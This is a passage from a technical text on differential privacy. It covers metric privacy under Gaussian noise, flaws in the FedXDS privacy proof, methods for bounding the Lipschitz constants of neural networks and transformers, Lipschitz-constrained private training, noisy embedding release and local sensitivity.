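A proof that covers only short distances does not by itself show that the claim fails at long ones. The exact condition settles the matter. Let c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), so that σ = cL/ε, and take two inputs whose outputs are the full Lρ apart. The ratio of output distance to noise is then μ = Lρ/σ = ερ/c, and the actual δ at level ερ is

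δ(ρ) = Φ(ερ/(2c) − c) − e^(ερ) · Φ(−ερ/(2c) − c).

For an intended δ of 10⁻⁵, c is 4.845. The claim then holds only up to ερ ≈ 8.43, because the classical formula gives too little noise beyond that point. At ερ = 47 the actual δ is 0.46, and it tends to 1 as the distance grows further.

With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss grows faster with distance than metric privacy allows. The mean loss is μ²/2 = (ερ)²/(2c²), which grows with the square of the distance, while the permitted loss ερ grows in proportion to the distance. The mean loss reaches this limit at ερ = 2c² ≈ 47. At that distance the loss exceeds the limit in half of all releases, and at larger distances, in more than half.

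For any σ, the mean loss L²ρ²/(2σ²) exceeds ερ once ρ is greater than 2εσ²/L², and adding more noise only increases this threshold. So if f is the identity on an unbounded space, no finite amount of Gaussian noise gives metric privacy at a fixed ε and any fixed δ below 1.

### The default setting in FedXDS

Hoefler and colleagues use ε = 20 unless they state otherwise. They don't specify δ or the range of pixel values in the paper or its supplement, and without the range, ε = 20 per unit of distance has no definite meaning. If δ = 10⁻⁵ and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives σ = 4.845/20 ≈ 0.242. The table shows the resulting protection for pairs of images whose outputs are as far apart as the images themselves. In the last column, an attacker knows both candidate images and accepts a false positive rate of 5%.

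| Distance ρ | Claimed level ερ | Actual δ at that level | Level that holds with δ = 10⁻⁵ | Attacker's true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| 0.42 | 8.4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 | 54% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 25 | 99.3% |
| 2.35 | 47 | 0.46 | 88 | nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 110 | nearly 1 | 354 | nearly 100% |

These distances are small for images. The classical proof covers distances only up to 0.05. If every value of a 32-by-32 colour image changes by the same amount, a distance of 0.05 changes each value by less than a quarter of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A distance of 1 changes each value by fewer than five steps, and the attacker can already tell the two images apart almost every time.

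The guarantee would be weak even if the formula were correct. At distance 1, ε = 20 allows some outputs to be about 485 million times as likely under one image as under the other. The supplement obscures this by stating that the output distributions of any two images lie within a factor of e^ε, without multiplying ε by the distance between the images.

If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, all distances are 255 times larger, but the formula still gives σ = 0.242 because masking has the same Lipschitz constant on either scale. The noise is then so small that rounding each noisy value to the nearest whole number recovers about 96% of the retained values exactly. Hoefler and colleagues nevertheless list scale invariance as an advantage of their sensitivity, on the grounds that rescaling the inputs does not require recalibrating the noise. To keep the same guarantee on the larger scale, a client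 would have to divide ε by 255 or multiply σ by 255.

### A mask that depends on the image

All these figures assume that masking has Lipschitz constant 1. Let m be a vector of zeros and ones that marks which pixels to keep, and write x ⊙ m for the image x with the other pixels set to zero. If m is the same for every image, then

‖x ⊙ m − x′ ⊙ m‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖,

because masking removes some of the coordinate differences and leaves the others unchanged. Hoefler and colleagues use this inequality to show that masking is non-expansive, meaning that it never increases the distance between two images.

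In FedXDS, however, the mask depends on the image. An attribution method scores each pixel by its importance to a model's prediction, and the client keeps the highest-scoring pixels. Two images can therefore have different masks, m and m′, so the proof would need to bound ‖x ⊙ m − x′ ⊙ m′‖.

No such bound holds in general. Consider images of two pixels, and a rule that keeps the larger one:

(1.00, 0.99) → (1.00, 0) and (0.99, 1.00) → (0, 1.00).

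The inputs are 0.014 apart and the outputs 1.41 apart, so the distance has grown by a factor of 100. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 raises the factor to 1,000, so this function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Some of the attribution methods in FedXDS give this rule for a very simple model. Gradient × Input, for example, multiplies each pixel by the slope of the model's output with respect to that pixel. If the model adds the two pixels, both slopes are 1, so the scores are the pixel values. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which performs best in the paper, distributes the model's output among the pixels according to their contributions. For this model, it ranks the pixels in the same order.

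Metric privacy at ε = 20 would limit the privacy level for these two inputs to 0.28. With σ = 0.242, the actual δ at that level is 0.996 instead of 10⁻⁵. An attacker can therefore almost always tell apart the outputs for two nearly identical images.

A client can restore the Lipschitz bound by fixing one mask before looking at the private images, perhaps using public ones. A mask that depends on the image requires a different sensitivity bound. Suppose the client always keeps exactly 307 of the 1,024 pixels, or 921 colour values between 0 and 1. Two masked images then differ in at most 1,842 values, so they are at most √1,842 ≈ 43 apart. If all images are treated as neighbours, the exact condition requires σ ≈ 12 for ε = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This is less than the 16 required without a mask, but about 50 times the 0.242 from the formula.

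### Noise on the retained pixels only

Hoefler and colleagues write in the main text that masking lowers the sensitivity and therefore the noise. In the supplement, they concede that the unmasked image also has Lipschitz constant 1, so the formula gives the same σ with and without a mask. They instead attribute masking's advantage to adding noise to fewer pixels.

The supplement counts noise only on the retained pixels and adds the error from setting the others to zero, but the paper defines the mechanism as adding noise to every pixel after masking. With σ = 0.242, the expected squared norm of the noise is 3,072 · 0.242² ≈ 180 under the definition and about 54 under the supplement's count if 30% of the pixels are retained. If the client follows the definition, it does not get this reduction.

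If the client instead adds noise only to the retained pixels, the others remain exactly zero. A pixel with Gaussian noise has probability 0 of being exactly zero, so anyone who receives the image can recover the mask. If two images have different masks of the same size, at least one pixel is exactly zero in every output from the first image and nonzero with probability 1 in an output from the second, so the inequality holds only for δ = 1, whatever σ is. The mask itself can be revealing, since Hoefler and colleagues report that LRP selects connected regions that represent parts of objects.

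### What the experiments measure

The errors in the proof do not affect the accuracy results. The method works well at its main task, training a model on unevenly distributed data. With LRP, it had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons on three standard image datasets. For one division of CIFAR-10 among 10 clients, it reached 83.5%, compared with 72.9% for the usual averaging of client models and 82.6% for FedFed, a rival method that also shares noisy features. With 100 clients, the figures were 80.3%, 60.9% and 78.9%.

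More noise reduced accuracy surprisingly little. With 10 clients, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.1% when ε was lowered from 20 to 5, which quadruples σ. That is still well above the 72.9% without sharing, so the method might tolerate the extra noise that some correct guarantees require.

Hoefler and colleagues also tested the privacy of the shared images with two attacks. In one, an attacker trains a model on the shared images and uses its responses to infer whether a particular image was among the originals. In the other, a neural network learns to reconstruct the original images from the noisy ones. At the same noise level, both attacks did worse against masked images than unmasked ones. This is plausible, because masking most of the pixels leaves less information for reconstruction.

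These results do not validate the guarantee. A successful attack proves that a release leaks at least a certain amount, but when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. The reconstruction test measures the average similarity between original and reconstructed images, whereas the guarantee must hold for the worst pair. Such a test could easily miss a pair of nearly identical images with different masks.

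The results for the membership attack are given as recall, the share of actual members that the attacker identifies. Recall means little without the false positive rate, because an attacker who calls every image a member has 100% recall.

### Limiting the distance between neighbours

The simplest fix is to treat only inputs within a distance r of each other as neighbours. The sensitivity is then at most L·r, and the exact condition gives the noise needed for any ε and δ. With a fixed mask, r = 1, ε = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the required σ is 0.290, 20% more than the 0.242 from the formula. Lowering ε to 1 for stronger privacy raises the required σ to 3.73.

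In *Power Mechanism*, Vepakomma and Ponkshe (2025) apply the same idea to embeddings of tabular data. They start from metric privacy without δ, which they call Lipschitz privacy. For a single record, if neighbours are at most λ apart, a privacy level of ε per unit of distance gives ordinary ελ-differential privacy.

PixelDP, which Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an early method that treated inputs within a radius as neighbours. It was designed to protect image classifiers against attackers who change an image slightly so that it is mislabelled. PixelDP adds noise inside the network and calibrates it to the Lipschitz constant of the preceding layers multiplied by the largest change the attacker may make. Lecuyer and colleagues used the classical formula, whose proof applied because they fixed the radius and kept ε at most 1.

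The purpose was to keep the label stable, not to hide the image. Differential privacy limits how much the average score of each label, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change within the radius. Let p be the winning label's average score and q the highest average score of any other label. After the attacker's change, the winner still scores at least e^(−ε)·(p − δ), and no other label scores more than e^ε·q + δ. The winner therefore cannot change if

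p > e^(2ε)·q + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

With ε = 0.5 and a tiny δ, a winning label with an average score of 0.75 is safe if no other label scores more than 0.25, because e · 0.25 ≈ 0.68, which is below 0.75. Later in 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the exact radius for Gaussian noise added directly to the image, σ·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2, so that case no longer requires ε and δ.

### Guarantees that suit Gaussian noise

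The guarantee can cover inputs at any distance, without a fixed radius, if its privacy parameter grows with distance in the same way as the privacy loss. For two inputs at distance ρ, Gaussian noise satisfies the definition of μ-Gaussian differential privacy with μ = Lρ/σ, even in an unbounded space. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues define a metric version of Gaussian differential privacy of this kind.

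In terms of Rényi divergence, the corresponding bound for order α is

D_α ≤ αL²ρ²/(2σ²),

which grows with the square of the distance. Liang and Yi's concentrated geo-privacy, from 2023, has this form. *Privacy-Preserving Resilient Vector Consensus* (2024) adopts it for computations in which several parties agree on a common vector, partly because it works with Gaussian noise. The square also appears in ordinary differential privacy when a whole group of people changes its data. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows that a group of s people can move the output s times as far as one person, which multiplies the bound on the mean privacy loss by s².

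A reader who prefers ε and δ can convert this bound separately for each distance. *A Fast Algorithm for Adaptive Private Mean Estimation* (2023) derives a conversion from Rényi divergence that, with μ = Lρ/σ, becomes

ε(ρ) = μ²/2 + μ·√(2 ln(1/δ)).

The first term dominates at long distances and the second at short distances, where ε(ρ) is roughly proportional to ρ, as in metric privacy. For σ = 0.242, δ = 10⁻⁵ and L = 1, the formula gives ε = 28 at distance 1 and ε = 367 at distance 5.5, slightly above the exact values of 25 and 354.

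Mukherjee and Lokam also define a metric version of Rényi differential privacy, but their bound is ερ, proportional to the distance itself. Gaussian noise satisfies it only up to ρ = 2εσ²/(αL²) if f attains its Lipschitz bound. This restriction disappears if no two outputs are more than B apart, because their squared distance is then at most B·Lρ, so D_α is at most αBLρ/(2σ²). Mukherjee and Lokam use this trick to analyze noisy gradient descent, where B comes from a limit on the size of the gradients.

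### Noise for pure metric privacy

It is also possible to keep the original definition, without δ, by changing the noise. Let the density of the noise vector z be proportional to

e^(−ε‖z‖/L).

For any output y, the density under x divided by the density under x′ is

e^(ε(‖y − f(x′)‖ − ‖y − f(x)‖)/L) ≤ e^(ε‖f(x) − f(x′)‖/L) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)).

The first step uses the triangle inequality and the second uses the Lipschitz bound. Neither requires ερ to be small, so the guarantee holds for every pair of inputs, however far apart. Mukherjee and Lokam give this proof for L = 1. For locations on a map, the mechanism is the two-dimensional Laplace noise that *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* describes.

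To generate the noise for an output with k coordinates, a program chooses a random direction and draws the length from a gamma distribution with shape k and scale L/ε. The mean squared length is k(k + 1)L²/ε², so each coordinate has a standard deviation of √(k + 1)·L/ε. For L = 1, Mukherjee and Lokam give a bound on the mean squared length of order k·log²(k)/ε², which is incorrect for large k and greatly understates the noise.

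For a 32-by-32 colour image and ε = 20, the correct standard deviation is 2.77 per value, more than eleven times the 0.242 from the invalid formula. A point on a map has only two coordinates, so the same ε requires a standard deviation of 0.087 units of distance.

If the inputs lie in a bounded space, Gaussian noise can also satisfy metric privacy with a fixed δ. For any fixed σ, the actual δ at level ερ increases with distance. Its derivative with respect to μ is

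φ(c − μ/2) · [1 − c·R(c + μ/2)], with c = εσ/L,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and R(s) = Φ(−s)/φ(s) is less than 1/s, so the bracket is positive. It is therefore enough to check the exact condition for the largest possible distance. For images with values between 0 and 1, that distance is 55.4, and ε = 20 corresponds to a level of about 1,109. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and a fixed mask, the condition requires σ ≈ 1.29, which is less than half the standard deviation of the noise for pure metric privacy.

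## Proving a Lipschitz bound for a neural network

The calculations so far assumed the Lipschitz constant L was known. For a neural network it rarely is, so a curator has to prove an upper bound instead. The network here is a fixed public function that takes the private data as input.

### Multiplying over the layers

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer turns its input x into Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases. Subtracting two outputs cancels b, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm ‖W‖, usually called the spectral norm in the neural network literature. An activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Two common ones, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0) and tanh, have slopes between 0 and 1, so their Lipschitz constant is 1.

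Constants multiply under composition, so a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Scaman and Virmaux extend this rule to any function that software can differentiate automatically in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). Convolutions count as linear layers. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, and the result has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus the block's own constant. If each block's own constant is 1, twelve blocks with residual connections give a bound of 2¹² = 4,096.

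Software usually computes ‖W‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by WᵀW and rescales it to norm 1. ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a slightly low estimate. A safe alternative is to square WᵀW eight times and take the 512th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In exact arithmetic, this estimate is never too small, and for a matrix with 1,000 columns it is at most 0.7% too large.

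The product can be well above the true constant even for a tiny network. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, use one with two hidden neurons that approximates a cosine:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The first layer copies x to both neurons and has norm √2. The second layer subtracts one neuron from the other and also has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The slope of f is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two tanh terms. Both lie between 0 and 1, so |s₁ − s₂| is at most 1, and its maximum is about 0.93. The product is too large because the first layer moves both neurons in the same direction, while the second layer responds only to differences between them.

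### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two linear layers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a network's constant is below a given number.

The activations make the Lipschitz constant hard to compute exactly. Each ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so n hidden neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of slopes, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. The constant is the largest norm of W₂·diag(s)·W₁ over all patterns s that some input produces, where diag(s) is the diagonal matrix of slopes. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several algorithms that compute the constant exactly, such as mixed-integer programming, but they take exponential time.

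Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer to see how loose the product bound gets with depth. With only two inputs, they could search a fine grid for the steepest point and get very close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product of norms | Grid search | Steepest point in the data | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
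| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

For ten layers, noise scaled to the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would be about 1,100 times larger than necessary. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product is 36 million.

The improved method, SeqLip, splits the network into pairs of consecutive layers and finds the worst-case activation slopes for each pair. This lowers the bound because the direction a layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. If these directions are random and each layer stretches only one direction strongly, every activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of about π. In practice the gain is smaller. SeqLip gives 2,463 for the ten-layer network and about 5.5 million for AlexNet. The AlexNet figure isn't a guaranteed upper bound because it relies on a greedy search and an approximation of the weight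 matrices.

### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that analyzes the layers together. For one hidden layer, it works as follows.

Take two inputs that differ by u. At the i-th hidden neuron, let v_i be the difference before the activation and w_i the difference after it. The activation has slopes between 0 and 1, so w_i lies between 0 and v_i, and therefore w_i·(v_i − w_i) ≥ 0. The outputs differ by W₂w. Now suppose we can find weights t_i ≥ 0 such that, for v = W₁u and all vectors u and w,

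L²·‖u‖² − ‖W₂w‖² ≥ 2·[t₁·w₁(v₁ − w₁) + … + t_n·w_n(v_n − w_n)].

For differences that the network can produce, the right-hand side is at least 0, so ‖W₂w‖ ≤ L·‖u‖ and L is a valid Lipschitz bound. The condition is that a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and a semidefinite program can find the weights that make L smallest.

In the cosine example, v₁ = v₂ = u. With t₁ = t₂ = 1 and L = 1, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side is (u − w₁ − w₂)², which is never negative. This proves a Lipschitz bound of 1, which is half the product bound and close to the true constant of 0.93.

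Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions, with one weight per layer, one per neuron, or additional weights for pairs of neurons. They presented the version with pairs as the most accurate, but Pauli and colleagues showed that it is wrong. It assumes that

(w₁ − w₂)·((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0.

In the cosine example v₁ − v₂ = 0, so this would force w₁ = w₂. The two tanh terms would always have to change by the same amount, which they don't. The faulty version accepts every positive L for this network, however small, so a curator who trusted it would add almost no noise. The versions with one weight per neuron or per layer are correct. Someone who implements the method from a summary could still make the error, because the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states LipSDP with the set of weights from the lemma that Pauli and colleagues disproved.

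On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the version with one weight per neuron gave smaller upper bounds on L than earlier methods did. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that these bounds are nearly exact because they are close to the norm of W_K⋯W₁, which they call a lower bound on L. However, that norm can exceed L. For tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1), the norm and the LipSDP bound are both 2, but the steepest slope is only about 1.08, because no single x puts both terms at their steepest.

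Computation time grows quickly with layer width. With one weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. They also handled a network with 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product.

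Later methods mainly reduce the time and memory needed for deep networks. *ECLipsE* (2024) breaks the large matrix condition into one small step per layer and produces comparable bounds much faster than earlier methods. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with the number of layers, while the matrix in LipSDP does. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives further bounds of this kind from explicit solutions of a matrix inequality. With any of these methods, numerical solvers satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the curator should raise L slightly and check that the final matrix condition holds with some margin.

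### Sampled estimates are lower bounds

Estimating L from samples is much easier than proving a bound. One can record the largest gradient norm over many inputs, or the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over many pairs of inputs. Each of these values is at most L, so the largest is a lower bound on L. The network may be steeper between the samples, and in high dimensions the samples leave almost all of the input space unchecked.

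In Scaman and Virmaux's table, two estimates of the ten-layer network's maximum slope fall well below the 17.1 that a grid search finds. The steepest point in the data has slope 10.0, and simulated annealing, a randomised search for the maximum, finds only 5.8. Doubling the estimate as a safety margin would have been enough for the slope from the data but not for the one from simulated annealing.

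Underestimating L can greatly increase δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact condition gives a noise multiplier of 3.73. If the curator's value of L is half the true one, and some neighbours attain the true bound, the actual multiplier is 1.87 and δ rises to about 0.01, a thousand times the promised value. With the ten-layer estimates, δ would be about 0.004 for the value from the data and 0.06 for the one from simulated annealing. Sampling is still useful as a check on a proven bound. If a sampled slope exceeds the bound, the proof or the program contains an error. If the two are close, a better proof could lower the bound only slightly.

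### Attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain self-attention layers, which replace each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of all the vectors. In standard dot-product attention, the weights are proportional to the exponentials of dot products between linearly transformed vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that a dot-product self-attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded.

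A sequence of three numbers, without the linear maps, is enough to show the problem. Let the sequence be 0, 100, −100. The first number has dot product 0 with all three, so the weights are equal and its new value is 0. If we change the first number to 0.1, its dot products with the other two become 10 and −10, so nearly all the weight goes to 100 and the new value is almost 100. If we replace 100 with s, the slope at 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which grows without limit as s increases.

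Kim and colleagues prove the general case the same way. When one of N numbers is 0, the slope of its output is 1/N plus a constant times the variance of the sequence, and the variance has no upper bound.

Restricting the inputs to a bounded set gives a finite Lipschitz constant, because attention is differentiable with a continuous derivative. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for standard attention need such a restriction. The constant depends on the size of the set. In the example with three numbers, the slope can still reach 67 when they are limited to [−10, 10].

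Many transformers normalise each vector before the attention layer, which bounds the attention layer's inputs, but the normalisation is itself a steep function. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so it magnifies small changes to a vector whose coordinates are nearly equal. With the usual constant of 10⁻⁵ added to the variance, its Lipschitz constant can reach 316. For 24 such layers, the product rule would multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by about 10⁶⁰.

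Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention that has a finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. It computes the weights from squared distances instead of dot products, and it uses the same matrix for queries and keys, the two linear projections of the input that attention compares. For a sequence of N vectors, their bound in the Euclidean norm grows like √N·log N. The bound does not apply to a transformer already trained with standard attention.

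### Networks with a built-in bound

One can also keep the Lipschitz bound small during training, instead of bounding a finished network. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the layer has Lipschitz constant 1. This shrinks all the singular values, including those that were not too large. A spectral cap reduces only the singular values above a chosen limit.

Even when the product of the layers' bounds is 1, the layers may shrink the distances between most inputs. The outputs then lie close together, but the noise must still be calibrated to a constant of 1. Orthogonal layers avoid this by preserving all distances. Designers often combine them with an activation such as GroupSort, which sorts small groups of coordinates instead of setting the negative ones to 0.

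Transformers with small Lipschitz bounds have so far been much less accurate than unconstrained ones. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of internet text. They removed layer normalisation, changed the scaling inside attention and replaced each residual connection with a weighted average. A model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. With a bound of 10¹¹⁰, accuracy rose to 36.5%. To match the baseline, they needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. A much smaller model, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

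For these bounds, Newhouse and colleagues measure a sequence by its largest root-mean-square value over the tokens, not by its Euclidean norm. If a curator releases the vectors for all N tokens, and input and output vectors have the same dimension, the Euclidean constant can be larger by a factor of √N, which is 32 for 1,024 tokens. Using L = 10 to calibrate the Gaussian mechanism would then add too little noise.

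The true constant of the most accurate model may be far below 10²⁶⁴. None of its activations exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, but this is again a sampled value and doesn't bound the activations on other inputs. A curator could instead prove a limit on the size of the outputs. A classifier that ends in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, already has such a limit. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that two vectors of probabilities are at most √2 apart, whatever the rest of the network computes.

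### Private training without clipping

Lipschitz layers can also provide the bound that private training needs. DP-SGD must limit how much one record can contribute to the gradients, normally by clipping each record's gradient to a fixed norm. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) instead proves a limit from the network's structure.

For a linear layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is the product of two vectors: the gradient that arrives from the later layers and the layer's own input. Its norm is the product of their norms. Suppose a network has D linear layers without biases, each with Lipschitz constant K, inputs of norm at most X, activations that map 0 to 0, and a loss with Lipschitz constant ℓ in the network's output. The input to layer d then has norm at most K^(d−1)·X, and the gradient that arrives from the later layers has norm at most ℓ·K^(D−d).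 Their product is ℓ·K^(D−1)·X for every layer, so the gradient for all layers together has norm at most

√D · ℓ · K^(D−1) · X.

For ten layers, inputs in the unit ball and the usual cross-entropy loss (ℓ = √2), this bound is 4.5 if K = 1 and about 2,290 if K = 2. If K = ½, it is only 0.009, but the gradients also shrink, and Béthune and colleagues note that training becomes nearly impossible. They therefore keep K at 1 and use nearly orthogonal layers so that the actual gradients stay closer to the bound.

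Measured by the area under the ROC curve, the Lipschitz method scored lower than DP-SGD on six of nine tabular datasets, higher on two and the same on one. Most differences were small. The largest were on a marketing dataset, where it scored 82.2% and DP-SGD scored 90.0%, and on a small yeast dataset, where it scored 75.1% and DP-SGD scored 66.8%. Its main advantage is speed, because the computation needed to keep the layers Lipschitz doesn't depend on how many records each training step uses.

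Two details weaken the stated guarantees. The software enforces the constraint by power iteration, which can leave a layer's norm slightly above 1. Béthune and colleagues also shuffle the records but calculate ε as if they drew each batch independently at random, so the reported ε may not hold for the procedure they ran.

In *PrivDPR*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) normalise the weights and add layers to reach a small gradient sensitivity chosen in advance, then generate synthetic networks of people or web pages. They report better results than earlier methods on four datasets. However, a small sensitivity is not an advantage by itself, since when K = ½ the useful part of the gradient shrinks along with the noise.

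Rao and colleagues apply noise at the softmax instead. They treat the labels of the training images as public and replace the softmax probabilities with a probability vector drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, they report 88.2% accuracy at ε = 4, up from a previous best of 78.4%. But the training step then uses the private image again to compute gradients through the network. For example, the gradient for the last weight matrix contains the image's activations in the layer before. The step is therefore not post-processing, and making the randomised probabilities private does not by itself make the trained parameters private.

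### The cost of releasing one embedding

Even a perfect Lipschitz bound does not make the release of a single record cheap. Suppose a phone turns a private input in the unit ball into an embedding with 768 coordinates, using a public network with L = 1. Any two inputs are neighbours, so r = 2 and Δ ≤ 2. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact condition gives

σ = 3.73 · 2 = 7.46.

The noise vector has a typical norm of 7.46·√768 ≈ 207, while any two embeddings are at most 2 apart. Reducing that norm to 2 would require an ε of about 500 on the phone.

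Using fewer coordinates would not make two embeddings easier to tell apart. If someone knows that the original embedding is one of two equally likely candidates at the full distance of 2, their best possible guess from the noisy embedding is right with probability Φ(1/7.46) ≈ 55%, regardless of the number of coordinates. Differential privacy with ε = 1 allows up to 73%, so a different mechanism can preserve more information about a single record than Gaussian noise does.

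If a trusted curator averages 10,000 embeddings before adding noise, replacing one person moves the average by at most 2/10,000 = 0.0002. The same ε and δ then require only σ ≈ 0.00075, which gives noise with a typical norm of about 0.02.

### Shaping the noise to the task

A phone that has to release a single embedding can add less noise in the directions where noise does the most damage. Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* for embeddings that a known public model will process. A classifier usually responds strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all in others. They find these directions from the model's Jacobians, the matrices of its partial derivatives, at many public data points.

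Before adding noise, the phone rotates the embedding, stretches it along the directions that matter, and shrinks it along the others. If the norm of the result exceeds a fixed limit, the phone scales it down. It then adds equally strong noise in every direction and reverses the stretching, shrinking and rotation. This makes the final noise weaker in the directions that matter and stronger in the others.

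Stretching an embedding reduces the noise only if the phone also limits the norm of the result. Suppose only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional embedding in the unit ball matters, and the phone multiplies it by 4 and divides the second by 4. Without a limit, the sensitivity rises from 2 to 8, so the noise is four times larger, and dividing the first coordinate by 4 at the end only restores the original noise. With a limit of 1, the sensitivity stays at 2, and the same division cuts the noise in the first coordinate to a quarter. In exchange, the limit distorts some embeddings. The embedding (0.2, 0.9) becomes (0.8, 0.225), which is within the limit, so it isn't distorted. But (1, 0) becomes (4, 0), which the phone has to scale back to (1, 0), and the final division turns that into (0.25, 0).

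The limit also removes the need for a Lipschitz bound on the network that produces the embedding, because it bounds the sensitivity directly. The privacy proof requires the rotation, the stretching and the limit to come only from public information and to be fixed before the phone processes any private input. Under that condition, the last step is post-processing. The proof excludes computing the Jacobian at the phone's own private embedding, because different embeddings would then get noise of different shapes, and the shape could reveal which embedding it was.

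Ha and colleagues prove the privacy guarantee and measure how well the public model performs on the noisy embeddings. In their main image test, a classifier receives 64-dimensional embeddings of artificially brightened CIFAR-10 images and is 83.7% accurate without noise. At ε = 7.5, reshaping raised its accuracy from 11.8% to 19.9% with Laplace noise, and from 29.3% to 49.8% with PrivUnit2, a mechanism that releases a random vector biased towards the true direction. With Gaussian noise calibrated using the exact condition and no reshaping, accuracy was 13.2%. Replacing the Jacobian directions with random ones lowered accuracy to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes.

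In a second test, a linear model predicts a household's electricity use from its previous 16 days. Reshaping cut the error with Laplace noise at ε = 1 from 8.8 to 0.54 kilowatt-hours per half-hour, but an earlier method that trains on unprotected private data had an error of only 0.19. Reshaped Laplace noise beat that method only from ε = 4 upwards. For the images, none of the tested mechanisms combined strong privacy with useful accuracy. At ε = 1, the best reshaped one classified 14% correctly.

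## Functions without a usable Lipschitz constant

Some useful functions have no finite Lipschitz constant, and others have one far larger than their typical change between neighbouring datasets. The median is of the second kind. Take an odd number of incomes between 0 and 1,000,000, and call two datasets neighbours if one can be obtained from the other by replacing one income. On most real datasets, replacing one income barely moves the median. But if every income is 0 or 1,000,000 and the 0s outnumber the 1,000,000s by one, replacing a 0 with 1,000,000 moves the median from 0 to 1,000,000. The sensitivity is therefore 1,000,000, and noise calibrated to it hides the median completely.

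### Noise scaled to the actual data

It is tempting to measure how far one person could move the result on the dataset at hand, and to scale the noise to that. This quantity is the local sensitivity of f at x:

LS(x) = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all neighbours x′ of x.

The ordinary sensitivity Δ is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset. For the median income, the local sensitivity is the larger of the gaps between the median and the incomes just below and above it.

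*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011; conference version 2007) shows that when noise is scaled to the local sensitivity, the amount of noise leaks information. Suppose there are 10,001 incomes. In dataset A, 5,002 of them are 0 and the others are 1,000,000. In dataset B, one of the zeros has become 1,000,000, leaving 5,001 zeros. The median is 0 in both. In A the incomes next to the median are also 0, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the curator publishes exactly 0. In B the next income up is 1,000,000, so the curator adds a great deal of noise and publishes exactly 0 with probability 0. Because the two datasets are neighbours, the (ε, δ) inequality holds only for δ = 1.

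Setting a minimum noise level doesn't solve the problem. If the curator uses σ = 1 for A and σ = 1,000,000 for B, an output more than 10 from zero has probability about 10⁻²³ under A and nearly 1 under B.

### Clipping

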